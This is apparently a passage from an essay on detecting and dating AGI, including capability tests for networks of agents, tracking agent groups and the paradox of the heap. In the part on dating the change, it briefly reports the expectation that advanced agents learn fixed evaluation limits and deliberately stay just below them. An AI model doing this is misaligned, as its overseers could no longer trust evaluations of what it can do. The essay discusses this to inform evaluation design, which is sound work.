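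They would also need to test whether the network can do particular tasks that none of its members can. A member that fails a task once may have been unlucky, so each should get many attempts. A member with a 3% chance of success would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If every member fails all 100 attempts and the network succeeds in 80 out of 100, the researchers can be fairly confident that the network has an ability its members lack.

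This part of the test would miss some networks that seem to qualify as patchwork AGI. A network could consist of five agents, each excellent in two of the ten domains and useless in the other eight, and a program that sends every task to the right agent. It would pass in all ten domains, although no agent would pass in more than two. Yet it may never solve a task that all its agents fail, because each task falls within some agent's speciality. Researchers would have to include tasks that combine domains, such as translating a contract and then calculating the tax due under it. They should also report breadth separately.

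Researchers could look for stable groups by recording how much each pair of agents communicates and identifying the groups that communicate most. If a group has 40 agents one week, and 36 of them remain the next week alongside four new ones, the two versions share 36 of 44 agents, an overlap of 82%. A high overlap for months would suggest a lasting group. But if the owner deleted all 40 agents every night and started identical ones each morning under new names, the overlap would be zero, even though the group was doing the same work. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that copying and deletion make agents hard to track, and propose giving every agent a permanent identity that records its legal owner.

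A stable group of agents needn't be intelligent. Payroll agents might exchange thousands of messages with a bank's agents every month only to pay salaries. Nor does an intelligent group need to communicate constantly, since the agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof wrote a great deal between messages. The pattern of messages can help researchers decide which groups to test for intelligence, but they still need to run the test.

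Most of the necessary data are missing. Published figures for the A2A protocol don't include the tasks agents send one another, and companies have little reason to publish private logs. The studies of small teams used a few kinds of task and did not give each member a hundred attempts at each. Researchers would also need a record of what people contributed.

To date the change, researchers would have to repeat the whole test. If they ran it once a year, they could say only that the network became general between one year's test and the next. They would also have to keep some of their measures secret, because Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn fixed limits and stay just below them. If the network's abilities grow continuously, Tomašev and colleagues think the growth rate may be worth watching alongside any threshold.

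### What a blurred boundary shows

The lack of a date for the arrival of AGI does not imply that AGI is arriving gradually or that it has already begun.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the arrival of AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver coming north from Los Angeles won't see an obvious point where the Bay Area starts, though Los Angeles is clearly outside it and San Francisco is clearly inside. She could choose a county line as the boundary, and might then enter the Bay Area among farms, but the difference between the two cities doesn't depend on where she puts the line. Similarly, there could be an enormous difference between a chess program and an AGI even if no particular model marks the boundary.

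A change can be sudden even when its exact moment is unclear. How suddenly AGI arrives depends on how long AI takes to get from the easiest reasonable standard for AGI to the hardest. Suppose that people hold ten such standards, and that AI meets the easiest on 1 March and the hardest on 1 May of the same year. They could disagree about which day AGI arrived, but they should all agree that it arrived that spring, and quickly. If AI took twenty years to meet the same ten standards, AGI would have arrived gradually.

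AI ability can jump without any agreement that AGI has arrived. For example, ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

Sometimes sources disagree about when AGI arrives because they define it differently. The definitions used in OpenAI's charter and by Tomašev and colleagues could each give a precise date, and the two dates could still differ.

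According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that people won't find a turning point even when they look back. He may be right, but his prediction is about growth. Evidence for it would have to come from measurements of AI's abilities and their effects, and the economy could grow smoothly even if AI's abilities improved unevenly.

The claim that AGI has already begun may draw on a very old style of argument. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, so it seems arbitrary to call one AGI but not its predecessor. If some model in 2035 is AGI, then the one before it must be as well, and so on back to the models of 2026. But the same reasoning continues back to the chess programs of the 1990s and eventually to the pocket calculator. It also works in the other direction, since a calculator is not AGI, so nothing slightly better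 than a calculator is AGI, and therefore no machine ever will be. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Since the argument can be used to prove both that calculators are AGI and that AGI is impossible, it provides no evidence about Astra.

According to supervaluationism, one philosophical response to the paradox, a vague statement is true if it would be true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, false if it would be false wherever we could reasonably draw it, and otherwise neither. If Chen and colleagues' standard and ARC Prize's are both reasonable, and today's systems meet only the first, then "AGI exists" is neither true nor false in 2026. On this view, blurred boundaries leave a period in which the statement is unsettled, rather than making it true early.

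"AGI has begun" could also mean only that today's AI is on the way to AGI, even if AGI is still far off. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how sharp the boundary between AGI and earlier AI is. If AGI needs a separate invention, as Steven Byrnes believes, today's systems may not lead to it.
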